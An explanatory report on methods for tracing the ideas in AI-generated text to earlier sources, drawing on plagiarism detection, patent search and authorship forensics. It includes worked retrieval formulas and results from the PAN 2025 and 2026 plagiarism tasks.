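# Tracing the Ideas in AI Outputs to Their Sources: Methods from Plagiarism Research, Patent Examination and Authorship Forensics

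## What it means for an AI output to derive from a source

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, following patterns it learned from a very large collection of documents. Scientists, students and companies use these models to propose experiments, prove theorems and draft whole papers. Some of the results repeat earlier published work, which can be hard to notice because a model can restate a method in entirely new words and leave out the citation.

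Anyone tracing an AI output to its sources can borrow methods from three older fields. Plagiarism researchers compare suspicious texts with earlier ones, patent examiners decide whether an invention is new, and authorship analysts use writing habits to infer who wrote a text. Researchers in a newer field, training data attribution, study the model itself to estimate which training documents caused it to produce an output.

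A dispute in the summer of 2026 shows why derivation is contentious. OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its Astra model, including a better estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. According to Howlett's article *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof of that estimate depends on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper by the mathematician Steven Miller and a collaborator. OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own, which Miller calls research misconduct. Another of the results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas, but he criticized the company's publicity for ignoring them.

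An output *derives* from a work when it takes its substance from that work, by whatever route, so that it would have been different without the work. A proof can derive from an earlier paper just as much with perfect citations as with none. Plagiarism also requires that credit be missing. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) defines it as the uncredited appropriation of another person's "ideas, processes, results, or words". The rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 93.227* (2025), excludes credit disputes between former collaborators and stock phrases that describe a common method.

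Rules of this kind concern people, and a person who uses a model may not know that its text borrows from anyone. Mohammad Hosseini, a co-author of the commentary behind Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing*, wants the definition of misconduct to cover such users explicitly. Whether or not regulators agree, someone must first determine whether the output derives from an earlier work.

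### Degrees of reuse

Reuse can be more or less complete. Suppose a paper on leaking water pipes contains this invented sentence: "We measure pressure at night, when few taps are open, subtract the drop that our network model predicts, and dig first where the unexplained drop is largest." A model could reuse this sentence in four ways.

| Degree | Invented AI output | What remains of the source |
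|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | "We measure pressure at night, when few taps are open, subtract the drop that our network model predicts, and dig first where the unexplained drop is largest." | Every word |
| Paraphrase | "Our sensors log the mains after midnight, while consumption is low. We deduct the expected loss and start excavating at the sites with the greatest remainder." | The meaning of each clause, in the same order |
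| Same structure | "On public holidays we meter the flow into each district, let a neural network forecast normal use, and send out inspectors in order of forecast error." | The plan: a quiet period, a predicted baseline, a ranking by the gap between them |
| Same idea | "A van with a microphone drives through the city at four in the morning and records which streets hiss." | The insight that leaks stand out when nobody is drawing water |

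The scale resembles one that plagiarism researchers already use. *Academic Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Meuschke and Gipp, 2019) reviewed 239 papers and sorted plagiarism by the layer of language it affects. As *A Survey of Plagiarism Detection Systems* (2022) summarises the typology, plagiarism may preserve the characters, only the sentence structure, only the meaning, or only the ideas and the layout of the argument. The last class combines structure and idea. The table separates them because they carry different weight as evidence. Three matching steps in the same order are harder to attribute to chance than one shared insight. *Idea-level reuse* means taking over a work's method, argument or structure and replacing its wording, as in the last two rows. Many paraphrases of a method also count, since they keep the whole method along with the meaning of each sentence.

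### Four questions that people confuse

Miller's complaint touches on several questions, and different specialists answer them.

Patent examiners check whether an idea was already public. They search the prior art, meaning everything that anyone made public before the patent application's filing or priority date, for a document that discloses every element of the claimed invention. If they find one, the inventor loses the patent even without having seen that document. A match with the prior art therefore proves that an idea is old, but not that it was copied. The argument in the sphere-packing proof has been public since 2016.

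Plagiarism researchers ask whether an output took an idea from a particular work. Their evidence is mostly details that the two texts share and that a common subject would not explain. They first search a large collection for candidate sources, which are earlier documents the idea might have come from, and then compare passages side by side. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* that a detector of AI writing cannot replace a plagiarism detector, because many researchers legitimately use AI to polish or expand their texts.

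Stylometry is used to identify who phrased a text by measuring writing habits, such as how often common words appear. PAN, a workshop series on stylometry and text forensics that began in 2007, runs yearly competitions in this kind of analysis. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which participants must mark every point in a text where the writing style changes. If a model has reworded an idea, such a test would at best identify the model as the writer, which nobody disputes.

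Style can also mislead a test meant to recognise ideas. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) studies how to tell human scientific ideas from AI-generated ones. The researchers took research problems from 846 computer science papers, had six models propose solutions, and paraphrased both the human and the machine ideas several times. Without the paraphrasing, a classifier might have appeared to recognise ideas when it had only picked up the style of scientific papers.

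Training data attribution, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it, estimates how a model's output would change if the developer removed one training example or gave it a different weight. This effect is similar to derivation, but either can occur without the other. Suppose that the paper on leaking pipes never entered the training data, but a textbook chapter summarising it did. The model's proposal derives from the paper by way of the textbook, yet no attribution method could find the paper among the training documents. If ten textbooks repeat the paper's method, removing any one of them may change nothing. A document can also alter an output without supplying the idea, for instance by teaching the model a notation.

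### How a model comes to hold an idea

Investigators say an author had *access* to a source if they could have seen it. A language model can gain access by five routes, and each leaves different records with different people.

A model gets most of its material in **pretraining**, the first and largest stage of training, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the text of an enormous collection well. The developer holds this collection, which is the record of what the model was trained on. Mossel (2026) writes in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that none of the major commercial models has public training data, with IBM's Granite models as an exception. He asks developers who credit a discovery to an AI to publish the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself, and the full log of prompts and responses. Even in searchable data,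 an idea may be hard to find because it appears in another formulation or another language. Investigators can't simply ask the model either, because Mossel notes that current models don't track which documents a stretch of output came from and often invent the references they give on request.

**Later training** uses smaller, more selective sets of material, such as worked solutions or texts from one profession. Either the developer or the company that adapted the model holds the records. Many commercial models change continuously, so an investigator may be unable to test the version that produced the disputed output.

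**User data** is the hardest route for outsiders to check. People type unpublished work into AI products, and the provider may use some of it for training. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI excludes business accounts from training by default and lets holders of personal accounts opt out. The controversy concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems for almost a year and had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

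Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions or given it access to them. In a statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), he says he learned that the model did not look up user data but got no answer about training. He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was accusing nobody. OpenAI replied publicly that its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified usage data had helped, though it considered this unlikely. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the company later categorically denied that two months of Codex prompts had any influence.

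The essay *your data never left your computer* (2026) observes that the company's first answer was the only evidence Buckmaster had. The relevant records are extensive, since by OpenAI's count its agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, but they belong to one party in the dispute. Even with access to them, a log of what the agents did would not show what an earlier round of training had put into the model.

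Ideas that come from the **prompt** are easier to trace. A user may give the model the decisive idea, perhaps without noticing, and the transcript will show it. Both the user and the provider usually have a copy. Mossel complains that claims of AI discovery rarely include the transcript, and adds that a single transcript may not be enough, since many products carry over summaries of earlier chats.

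Finally, a model that works as an agent can search the web and read **documents fetched during the task**. If the operator keeps the log of the agent's searches and downloads, it lists every document the agent opened. This is the best documented of the five routes. Experimenters can also repeat the run with a document missing. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) withheld supplied papers one at a time to see which had shaped an idea.

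An outsider may therefore be able to prove that a source reached the model through the prompt or the fetched documents. For the other routes, the outsider needs the developer's cooperation or has to argue from publication dates and resemblance.

### The measures, with an example

Suppose a journal checks 200 AI-written proposals, of which 40 derive from an earlier paper and 160 do not. Its software flags 38 proposals, 30 correctly and 8 incorrectly. *Recall* is the share of derivative proposals that the software flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. *Precision* is the share of flagged proposals that are derivative, here 30 of 38, or 79%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-derivative proposals that the software flags, here 8 of 160, or 5%. The last two figures are easy to confuse. Although the false-positive rate is only 5%, about one in five flagged proposals is not derivative.

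Researchers often measure a search's recall within its first results. If a text has four sources and three of them appear among the top ten documents, recall at ten is 75%.

Such searches often score similarity in one of two ways. *BM25* is a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so a shared "excavating" counts for more than a shared "the". *Embedding similarity* measures how close two texts' *embeddings* are. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained program assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The original sentence about leaks and its paraphrase share almost no informative words, so BM25 would score the pair low, but their embeddings should be close. Both would also be close to the embedding of a text by an engineer who had devised a similar method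 independently.

### Why rewording makes the question hard

Ordinary matching software looks for identical strings of text. *State of the Art in Detecting Academic Plagiarism* (2013) reports that this works on verbatim and moderately disguised copies, but identifies paraphrase, translation and the theft of ideas as the open problem. In *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, Lee, Le and colleagues (2022) built a detector to compare the output of GPT-2, an early language model, with its training data, and first tested it on labelled examples of plagiarism. Recall was 0.99 for verbatim copies, 0.72 for paraphrases and 0.41 for ideas. Precision was at or near 1 throughout, meaning few of the passages it flagged were false positives. On a second set of examples, recall for ideas was only 0.30.

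Their "idea" category meant a passage that condenses or expands another passage, which is closer to paraphrase than to the example of the van with the microphone. Those tools are now old, but the gap remains. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) found that automated detectors were inadequate against deliberately reworded research proposals, even though human experts could match a number of AI-written proposals to earlier papers.

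Better software would solve only part of the problem, because similar ideas also arise without copying. Two people may reason from the same facts to the same method, or both may draw on the same earlier work, called a *common source*. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams in the Navier–Stokes case relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, so their proofs would likely resemble each other somewhat even if neither team had seen the other's drafts.

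Rewording removes the best evidence against coincidence. Two papers that share six identical sentences about leaking pipes almost certainly go back to one text. But if they share only the idea that leaks are easiest to find at night, any water engineer could have thought of it independently, and so could a model trained on many engineers' writing.

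## Finding the candidate sources

Someone who suspects that an AI output derives from earlier work, but does not know which work, has to search for it. Plagiarism researchers call this stage *source retrieval*. A program compares the suspicious text with a large collection of earlier documents and returns a ranked list of candidate sources, which a person or a slower program then examines closely. Recall matters most at this stage, because nobody will examine a source that the search missed, while a wrong candidate only wastes some reading time.

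### From a suspicious text to a ranked list

The program first cuts the text into queries. Suppose an AI-written paper on water networks takes its leak detection method from one article and its schedule for repair crews from another. Searching with the whole paper tends to return documents that slightly resemble all of it, such as a general survey of water management. A single sentence about night-time pressure probably draws on one source, so searching with that sentence is more likely to find the leak article.

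Each query then goes through two searches. The first matches words, usually with BM25. A document's score is a sum over the words of the query, and each word *t* adds

idf(*t*) × *f* / (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*/*A*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *L* is the document's length and *A* is the average document length in the collection. Researchers usually set the constants *k* between 1.2 and 2 and *b* between 0.5 and 0.8. The first factor, the *inverse document frequency*, measures how rare the word is. In *Lecture 4* of a university course on information retrieval, Zhang (2025) calculates it by dividing the number of documents in the collection by the number that contain the word and taking the logarithm.

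In a collection of 100,000 papers, suppose that 20,000 contain "pressure" and only 20 contain "hydrophone", an underwater microphone. With natural logarithms, the weights of the two words are 1.6 and 8.5. With *k* at 1.5 and a document of average length, the second factor is 0.40 for a word that occurs once and 0.87 for a word that occurs ten times. A single occurrence of "hydrophone" therefore adds 3.4 points, more than the 1.4 points from ten occurrences of "pressure". The second factor never exceeds 1, so "pressure" can add at most 1.6 points, however often it occurs. The part with *b* lowers the score of long documents because they contain more words of every kind.

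The second search looks for the paragraphs in the collection whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This can find concepts that go by another name. Particle physicists, for example, use both "beam-induced background" and "backgrounds from muon decays" for the same unwanted signals in a detector. *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026), which describes a search tool for physicists, gives this pair as an example of what BM25 misses. But embeddings lose detail that a word search keeps. Two papers on acoustic leak detection may have nearly identical embeddings even if only one mentions the hydrophone that appears in the suspicious text.

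The program now has two rankings to merge. Their scores are on different scales, so adding them directly would make little sense. *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* (Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher, 2009) proposed a method that uses only each document's position in the rankings. A document at rank *r* in a ranking receives 1/(60 + *r*) points from it, and the program adds up the points from both rankings.

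Suppose document A comes first in the word search and 50th in the embedding search, while document B comes fifth in both. A receives 1/61 + 1/110, or 0.0255. B receives 1/65 + 1/65, or 0.0308, so it ranks first. Without the constant 60, A would score 1.02 and B 0.40. The constant limits how far a single search can lift a document. Its exact value matters little. In this example, any constant above about 3.8 puts B first. Cormack and colleagues found the same when they merged the results of 30 configurations of a search engine. Their quality measure, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.207 without the constant, 0.215 at 60 and 0.210 at 500. The best single configuration scored 0.202.

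The preference for agreement can rank a source too low when a model has thoroughly reworded it. Such a source may come first in the embedding search but be missing from the word search's list. Its score is then 1/61, or 0.0164, which is lower than the 0.0167 of a document ranked 60th in both searches. Some designers therefore give one ranking more weight than the other, as the physicists' tool allows.

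Finally, a slower program can *rerank* the best candidates. It reads the suspicious text together with each candidate, which would take too long for a whole collection but is feasible for a hundred or a thousand documents. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, do this with an ordinary language model. They have the model predict the suspicious paper piece by piece, once on its own and once with the candidate source placed in front of it. For each piece of text they compute

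gain = ln (probability with the source / probability without the source)

If the source raises the probability of "hydrophone" from 0.01 to 0.20, the gain is ln 20, or about 3.0. Because the borrowed passages may fill only a small part of a paper, the method averages only the largest 2% of the gains. That average makes up three quarters of a candidate's final score, and the original ranking makes up the other quarter. The method takes a lot of computation, since scoring 1,000 candidates for each of 200 papers means running the model 200,000 times. A high gain does not prove that a paper drew on the source, because a shared topic or terminology also makes a text easier to predict.

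### The PAN 2026 task

Greiner-Petter and colleagues tested searches of this kind on AI-written papers in the 2026 plagiarism task at PAN. Participants had to find the sources themselves, whereas in 2025 they received each suspicious text with its source and only had to match the paragraphs.

The organisers started from 1,000 papers on the preprint server arXiv and chose three companions for each, similar in subject but not near-duplicates. They divided these sets among four models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its own R1 model. Each model merged two papers from a set, then sometimes merged the result with a third paper, and sometimes that result with a fourth. In each round it combined the two abstracts, cut the result to about a third of its length, and wrote a full paper from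 this summary and the source material. The organisers told the models to paraphrase and not to copy large chunks.

The organisers selected 200 of the 898 usable papers, 50 from each model. Of these, 32 combine two sources, 122 combine three and 46 combine four, for a total of 614 sources. Two thirds of the papers draw on physics and nearly a third on computer science. Participants had to find the sources in a collection of scientific articles. The organisers put its size at 100,000, but Guo and colleagues, who used the same data, counted 86,822.

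Six teams made 26 submissions. The organisers added three simple baselines: BM25 with the whole paper as the query, embeddings of whole papers, and a program that only counts shared numbers. The table also includes a second set of papers, described below.

| System | Recall in top 10 | Recall in top 100 | Recall in top 10, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team JLP: single sentences, BM25 plus embeddings | 0.854 | 0.963 | not run |
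| Team ENGsTF: BM25 plus embeddings, with reranking | 0.671 | 0.840 | exceeded the time limit |
| Team FosuAI: paragraphs, BM25 only | 0.630 | returned only 10 results | 0.775 |
| Baseline: BM25 | 0.577 | 0.782 | 0.550 |
| Baseline: embeddings | 0.445 | 0.726 | 0.533 |
| Baseline: shared numbers | 0.170 | 0.220 | 0.087 |

JLP's system missed about one source in seven in its first ten results, and about one in 27 in its first hundred. The team tuned the system on 200 synthetic papers it had built from the collection. Single sentences worked better as queries than longer passages of up to ten sentences or the whole document. For each sentence, the system merged a BM25 ranking and an embedding ranking by reciprocal rank fusion. It then added up each source's scores over all sentences, so a source behind twenty sentences of the paper is counted twenty times.

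Experiments by Guo and colleagues also suggest that query size is a major factor. With one embedding model, recall in the top ten rose from 0.520 to 0.732 when they searched with sentences instead of the whole paper. BM25's recall rose less, from 0.519 to 0.604. An embedding of a whole paper summarises it in one list of numbers, so it loses whatever belongs to only one of three sources. BM25 still counts each rare word in a long query.

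Plain BM25 beat the whole-paper embeddings because of rare words, even though the models had been told to paraphrase. Greiner-Petter and colleagues point out that papers in physics and computer science are full of highly specific terms, which often survive heavy rewording. A model can replace "dig" with "excavate", but a named algorithm or a type of detector usually has no synonym, and changing its name would change the meaning or make the text unintelligible to specialists. A few surviving terms are enough, because BM25 gives rare terms the most weight and a long paper contains many of them.

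The program that matched only numbers found just 17% of the sources in its top ten, although the organisers had expected numbers to survive paraphrasing too, since models rarely alter them. One likely reason is that many unrelated papers contain the same values, such as a temperature of 300 kelvin or a significance level of 0.05. Also, a paper that borrows a method may leave out the source's distinctive measurements.

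Reranking gave mixed results. When ENGsTF replaced its original scores with those of a reranking program, recall in the top ten fell from 0.648 to 0.565. Blending the two sets of scores raised it to 0.671. Guo and colleagues' reranking method raised recall in the top ten from 0.858 to 0.904, but they had chosen their settings on 160 of the same 200 papers, so only 40 were new to the method. A reranker cannot recover a source that the first search left out of its list, and in Guo and colleagues' test 1.5% of the sources were missing even from the top 1,000.

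The method of merging rankings made a large difference to their first-stage result. Merging three rankings by reciprocal rank fusion with equal weights gave 0.769, while a formula that relies mainly on the ranking by sentence embeddings, with small corrections from BM25 and a search of abstracts, gave 0.858.

### Why a good score can hide missing sources

The organisers ranked the teams by a measure called *nDCG*, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. It rewards a search for placing the most important sources near the top. Each document receives a relevance grade, which is 0 for anything that is not a source. A document with grade *g* at rank *i* adds

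(2^*g* − 1) / log₂(*i* + 1)

to the total. The program then divides the total by the best total that any ranking could reach, so a perfect result scores 1.

For a paper with three sources, the organisers gave the most influential source grade 2 and the others grade 1, so their values are 3, 1 and 1. A perfect ranking earns 3/1 + 1/1.585 + 1/2, or 4.13. A search that ranks the main source first but misses the other two earns 3, which gives it a fairly high score of 3/4.13, or 0.73. A search that ranks the two lesser sources first and second but misses the main one scores only 0.39.

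Greiner-Petter and colleagues found that results clustered at this value of 0.73 for every team except the best and the worst. In the clustered cases, the search had found the last paper that the model merged and missed the first two. The organisers had graded the last source highest because the earlier ones had passed through more rounds of rewriting. JLP's results have no such cluster, so the generated papers still contained traces of the early sources that a finer search could find. Papers by gpt-oss and Qwen generally scored higher than those by the two small Llama-based models, which probably kept less of the early sources.

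An investigator should therefore report recall along with nDCG, and say how many sources the search is supposed to find. If the aim is only to establish that a paper has at least one unacknowledged source, the rank of the first true source may be enough. Even BM25 did well on this measure, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first true source) of 0.83, against 0.98 for JLP. These figures overstate how well either method finds all of an output's sources.

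### How far the result carries over

The recall of 0.854 was measured on 200 model-written papers selected partly because their sources seemed traceable. After discarding the shorter papers, the organisers had two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate each remaining paper on its searchable clues, on whether traces of several sources were visible, and on whether the clues were spread across the sections. Papers lost points if their sources were too obvious or looked nearly unrecoverable. GPT-5.4 then used these ratings to choose the final 200. In Gemini's ratings, the chosen papers averaged 8.0 out of 10 and the rejected ones 5.9.

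The second set of papers is less selective. The organisers gave gpt-oss the full text of three sources in a single prompt and asked for a new paper, specifying only the task and the length. They removed faulty outputs but did not filter for quality, which left 543 papers. FosuAI's recall in the top ten rose from 0.630 to 0.775, while plain BM25's fell from 0.577 to 0.550. Mean reciprocal rank fell for nearly every system, and BM25's dropped from 0.83 to 0.57. The organisers corrected these results after finding invalid queries in the first version.

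These results fit a set in which many papers keep plenty of material from all their sources and others keep almost none. The model was free to ignore a source or make up content. The organisers could not tell whether every paper still contained enough of its sources to count as plagiarism, so they did not use this set for the main ranking. JLP had not submitted its code, so its system was never run on these papers, and nobody knows whether it would have kept its lead.

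A more serious gap is that the task contained no authentic papers. On the task page, *Generative Plagiarism Detection 2026* (2026), PAN told participants that every suspicious paper had at least two sources and asked for up to 1,000 results for each. Bevendorff and colleagues had announced a harder version, in which a system would also have to recognise an authentic paper and report that the collection held no source for it, but the task as run omitted this part.

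The results therefore don't include a false-positive rate. JLP's program would still return the ten nearest documents for a paper that doesn't derive from anything in the collection, and the top one might look convincing. Even for the papers in the test, on average only two or three of the ten documents returned were sources.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest how often topical resemblance alone could mislead a search. They tested methods for detecting reuse on 1,600 pairs of news articles, with both articles in each pair covering the same event. BM25 with a threshold flagged 71% of the pairs as reuse, and the average gain from their own method flagged 63%. A more elaborate classifier, which uses the whole distribution of gains, flagged only two pairs (0.125%). Nobody had checked whether one article in a pair drew on the other, so some of the flagged pairs may be true cases. The figures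 also come from news, where two reports of one event share names and facts that two research papers need not share. Still, they show that a high BM25 score is not enough to justify an accusation.

The rewording in the task was also milder than it could have been. The models were given the sources and told to stay faithful to them, so they kept the technical vocabulary. When an idea moves to another field, that vocabulary is lost. The description of the van that listens for hissing streets shares hardly a word with the paper on pressure readings, so a search would have to connect them through the insight alone. Automated detectors already failed on the reworded research proposals that Gupta and Pruthi studied.

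### How patent searchers look for reworded ideas

Patent examiners faced this difficulty long before language models existed. Applicants have good reason to describe an invention in unfamiliar words, since that can make it appear newer or broaden what the patent covers. *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models* (Chikkamath, Andersson and Endres, 2026) gives the example that one patent may describe a "wireless power transfer system" where earlier documents use "inductive charging", "contactless energy transmission" or "resonant coupling". Patent searchers have three ways to deal with these differences in wording.

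Patent searchers broaden the terms by listing synonyms for each element of the invention. They join the synonyms with OR and the elements with AND. For the leaking pipes, the query might be: (leak OR seepage OR loss) AND (pipe OR main OR conduit) AND (night OR "low demand"). Wildcards catch different endings, so one entry covers "polymeric", "polymerized" and "polymerization". Proximity operators require two words to appear close together. Anyone can read and criticise such a query, and another searcher can repeat it exactly, which is not true of an embedding search.

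They also search by classification. Patent offices assign codes to each application according to its technical subject, whatever words it uses. In the international scheme, the group G01M 3 covers testing structures for leaks. A patent on night-time pressure readings and one on a van with a microphone could both carry a code from this group, so a searcher who goes through it would see both. But Chikkamath and colleagues note that two patents in the same subgroup may have no legal bearing on each other, while the decisive document may have a different code.

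The third way is to follow citations. A searcher who has found one relevant patent reads the documents it cites and then looks for later patents that cite it. This can lead to documents that share no words with the original query, because someone who understood the subject chose each citation.

All of these methods can be applied to AI outputs, although the four PAN teams that described their systems used only text. An investigator can assign an AI proposal a classification code by hand and search the patents and papers in that area. Even if the output has no references, the investigator can follow citations from one good candidate source to others. The investigator can also limit the search by date, as examiners do, to exclude anything that appeared after the output.

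A patent examiner can stop searching after finding a single document that discloses the whole invention, but an investigator tracing where an AI output's ideas came from should keep looking, because an earlier paper may be the source of both the output and the first candidate.

### Tests that do not measure searching

Because classification and citation searches take skilled labour, researchers want to know whether language models can do the work. Chikkamath and colleagues argue that some recent tests cannot show this. Their main example is a competition that the US Patent and Trademark Office ran on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. For each patent, the organisers supplied 50 "nearest neighbours" picked by an embedding model. Participants had to write a query of at most 50 words and symbols, using AND, OR and similar operators, that would return those 50 patents.

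Chikkamath and colleagues examined how the top six teams scored between 95.9 and 99.9 out of 100. The contest software counted words by the spaces between them, so the best team replaced spaces with hyphens to make a query of 17 units count as one. The organisers had also published the neighbours of each patent, so teams could search these known answers for combinations of words that occur in only one patent and join them into a query. One such combination included "lumos", a word that appears once in the patent it retrieves.

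None of this would help an examiner, who does not have the answers in advance. When Chikkamath and colleagues reran the sixth-placed method, it scored 72.7 on the contest's search engine and 15.0 on a different one. They also tried queries that used only the patent's own text. With extracted keywords, 9% of the first ten results were among the 50 neighbours. This rose to 39% when they added classification codes, but they also changed how the keywords were joined, so the codes may not account for the whole increase.

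Their deeper objection is that the test's correct answers, the 50 neighbours, are patents that one embedding model placed close together, and no examiner judged them relevant. A second, well-regarded embedding model returned at most 31% of them. The patents it returned instead may have been just as relevant, but the test counts them as errors. A program can therefore score well by imitating the first model, including its mistakes.

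MoZIP, a test of what language models know about intellectual property, has a similar flaw. In one part, a model must pick the matching patent from a few options already selected using BM25, an embedding model and shared classification codes, so the model being tested never has to search. The test also doesn't compare the models' performance with BM25's. Chikkamath and colleagues prefer the older CLEF-IP collections, begun in 2009, whose correct answers come from examiners' judgements and citations. On those collections, simple word searches that also use classification data have remained competitive with far more complicated systems, especially in recall.

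The PAN 2026 task meets these standards better than the Kaggle contest. It includes BM25 as a baseline, and its answers do not depend on any model's measure of similarity, because the organisers know which papers they gave to each model. However, a model does not necessarily draw on every paper it is given. Every system and baseline scored zero on one of the 200 papers. The organisers read it and found that it was about digital health tools and mental well-being, while one of its supposed sources was about turning stories into videos and the other was about a type of image-recognition network.

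## Comparing passages, citations and formulas after rewording

A search gives the investigator a list of candidate sources, but it does not prove that the suspicious text shares more than a subject with any of them. The next step is *text alignment*, marking which passages in the two documents correspond. Programs can still align many passages by meaning after a model has reworded them. But they also align passages that merely discuss the same thing, so some researchers compare parts of a paper that depend less on wording, such as its citations, formulas and figures.

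### How a program aligns two texts

An alignment program first splits both documents into sentences or paragraphs. It scores pairs of passages for similarity, usually by comparing their embeddings, and discards every pair below a threshold. Finally, it merges neighbouring matches into longer passages.

Suppose a suspicious text contains four consecutive sentences about leaking pipes. The table shows the closest passage in the source for each sentence, with invented scores.

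| Suspicious text | Closest passage in the source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Cities lose a good deal of drinking water." | "Old pipes waste water." | 0.71 |
| 2. "Our sensors log the mains after midnight." | "We measure pressure at night." | 0.86 |
| 3. "We deduct the expected loss." | "We subtract the drop that our model predicts." | 0.82 |
| 4. "We excavate where the remainder is greatest." | "We dig first where the unexplained drop is largest." | 0.85 |

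With a threshold of 0.80, the program keeps sentences 2 to 4 and merges them into one passage. At 0.70 it would also report the first sentence, which almost any paper on water networks could contain. At 0.84 it would drop the third sentence and report sentences 2 and 4 separately, unless its merging rule allows a one-sentence gap. Developers usually choose the threshold that works best on a set of labelled examples, so the choice depends on which examples they use.

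### The PAN 2025 task

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) tested alignment programs on papers that language models had partly reworded. Participants already had the possible source of each paper.

The organisers took 100,000 papers from arXiv and paired each with a very similar paper. In most pairs, they replaced between 20% and 100% of one paper's paragraphs with reworded paragraphs from the other. They matched the paragraphs by meaning, shared words and section title, so that the new text would fit its surroundings.

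One of three models reworded the text in each pair: Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, or Mistral with 7 billion. The organisers used three types of prompt. For 60% of the paragraphs, the model had to paraphrase for a professional audience. For 30%, it had to reword the paragraph with as little word overlap as possible. For the remaining 10%, it also saw the preceding text, so that the new paragraph would follow on smoothly.

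They planned for a quarter of the pairs to contain no plagiarism. In 5% of all pairs neither paper was changed, and in 20% a model had reworded some of one paper's own paragraphs without using the other paper. A plagiarism detector should not flag this rewording. The final set has 78,038 pairs, about 31% of them without plagiarism.

Four teams took part, and the organisers added four baselines. One, from PAN's 2012 competition, searches for overlapping word sequences. The other three use embeddings to match each paragraph to the closest one in the source. Of these, Linq uses a model built for searching text, and the other two use the general-purpose models Qwen2 and Llama.

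| System | Recall | Precision | Granularity | Plagdet | Plagdet on 2012 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq embeddings | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Team yukino | 0.46 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | not run |
| Team chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui | 0.32 | 0.51 | 1.21 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Team foshan-university | 0.56 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2 embeddings | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Llama embeddings | 0.40 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
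| Team jrluo | 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.39 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 2012 word matching | 0.05 | 0.54 | 2.20 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

These are *macro* averages, which give every passage equal weight, whatever its length. The programs had to mark exact stretches of text, so a program that finds only half of a borrowed paragraph gets partial credit. *Granularity* is the average number of separate reports per detected case, ideally 1. In the example above, a threshold of 0.84 without merging would produce two reports for one borrowed passage.

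*Plagdet* combines the three measures into one score:

plagdet = F1 / log₂(1 + granularity)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. For Linq, F1 is 2 × 0.83 × 0.45 / (0.83 + 0.45), or 0.58. Plagdet divides F1 by log₂(2.15), or 1.10, which gives 0.53. With a granularity of 1, the divisor is 1 and plagdet equals F1. A program that breaks every case into three pieces has a divisor of 2, which halves its score.

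Linq's high recall shows that embeddings can match a paraphrased paragraph to its source when word matching fails. The old baseline, which needs shared word sequences, found almost nothing. But fewer than half of the matches Linq reported were correct, so an embedding match is a reason to read both passages, not a basis for an accusation.

Precision was low partly because the organisers always paired similar papers, so even a paragraph with no borrowed material had a fairly similar paragraph in the other paper. The Qwen2 and Llama baselines flagged paragraphs that a model had only polished more often than paragraphs taken from the source, and Llama did so twice as often. The four teams' programs flagged the polished paragraphs less often than the borrowed ones.

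### Why the scores fell on older data

The organisers also ran the programs on data from the 2012 competition, and Linq's plagdet fell from 0.53 to 0.14. Its recall halved to 0.42 while its precision stayed at 0.44, which lowered F1 to 0.43. Its granularity rose from 1.15 to 7.99, so F1 was divided by 3.17. Had granularity stayed at 1.15, plagdet would have been 0.39, so more than half of the fall comes from reporting each case in about eight pieces.

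The 2025 programs suited the data their developers had tuned them on. The newer test replaced whole paragraphs, while PAN's earlier tests inserted single sentences or parts of sentences. The organisers say they should not have used their baselines' paragraph splitting on the older texts. The teams' programs mostly worked with sentences but did no better on those texts. Foshan-university's recall fell from 0.56 to 0.04, though its granularity stayed near 1.

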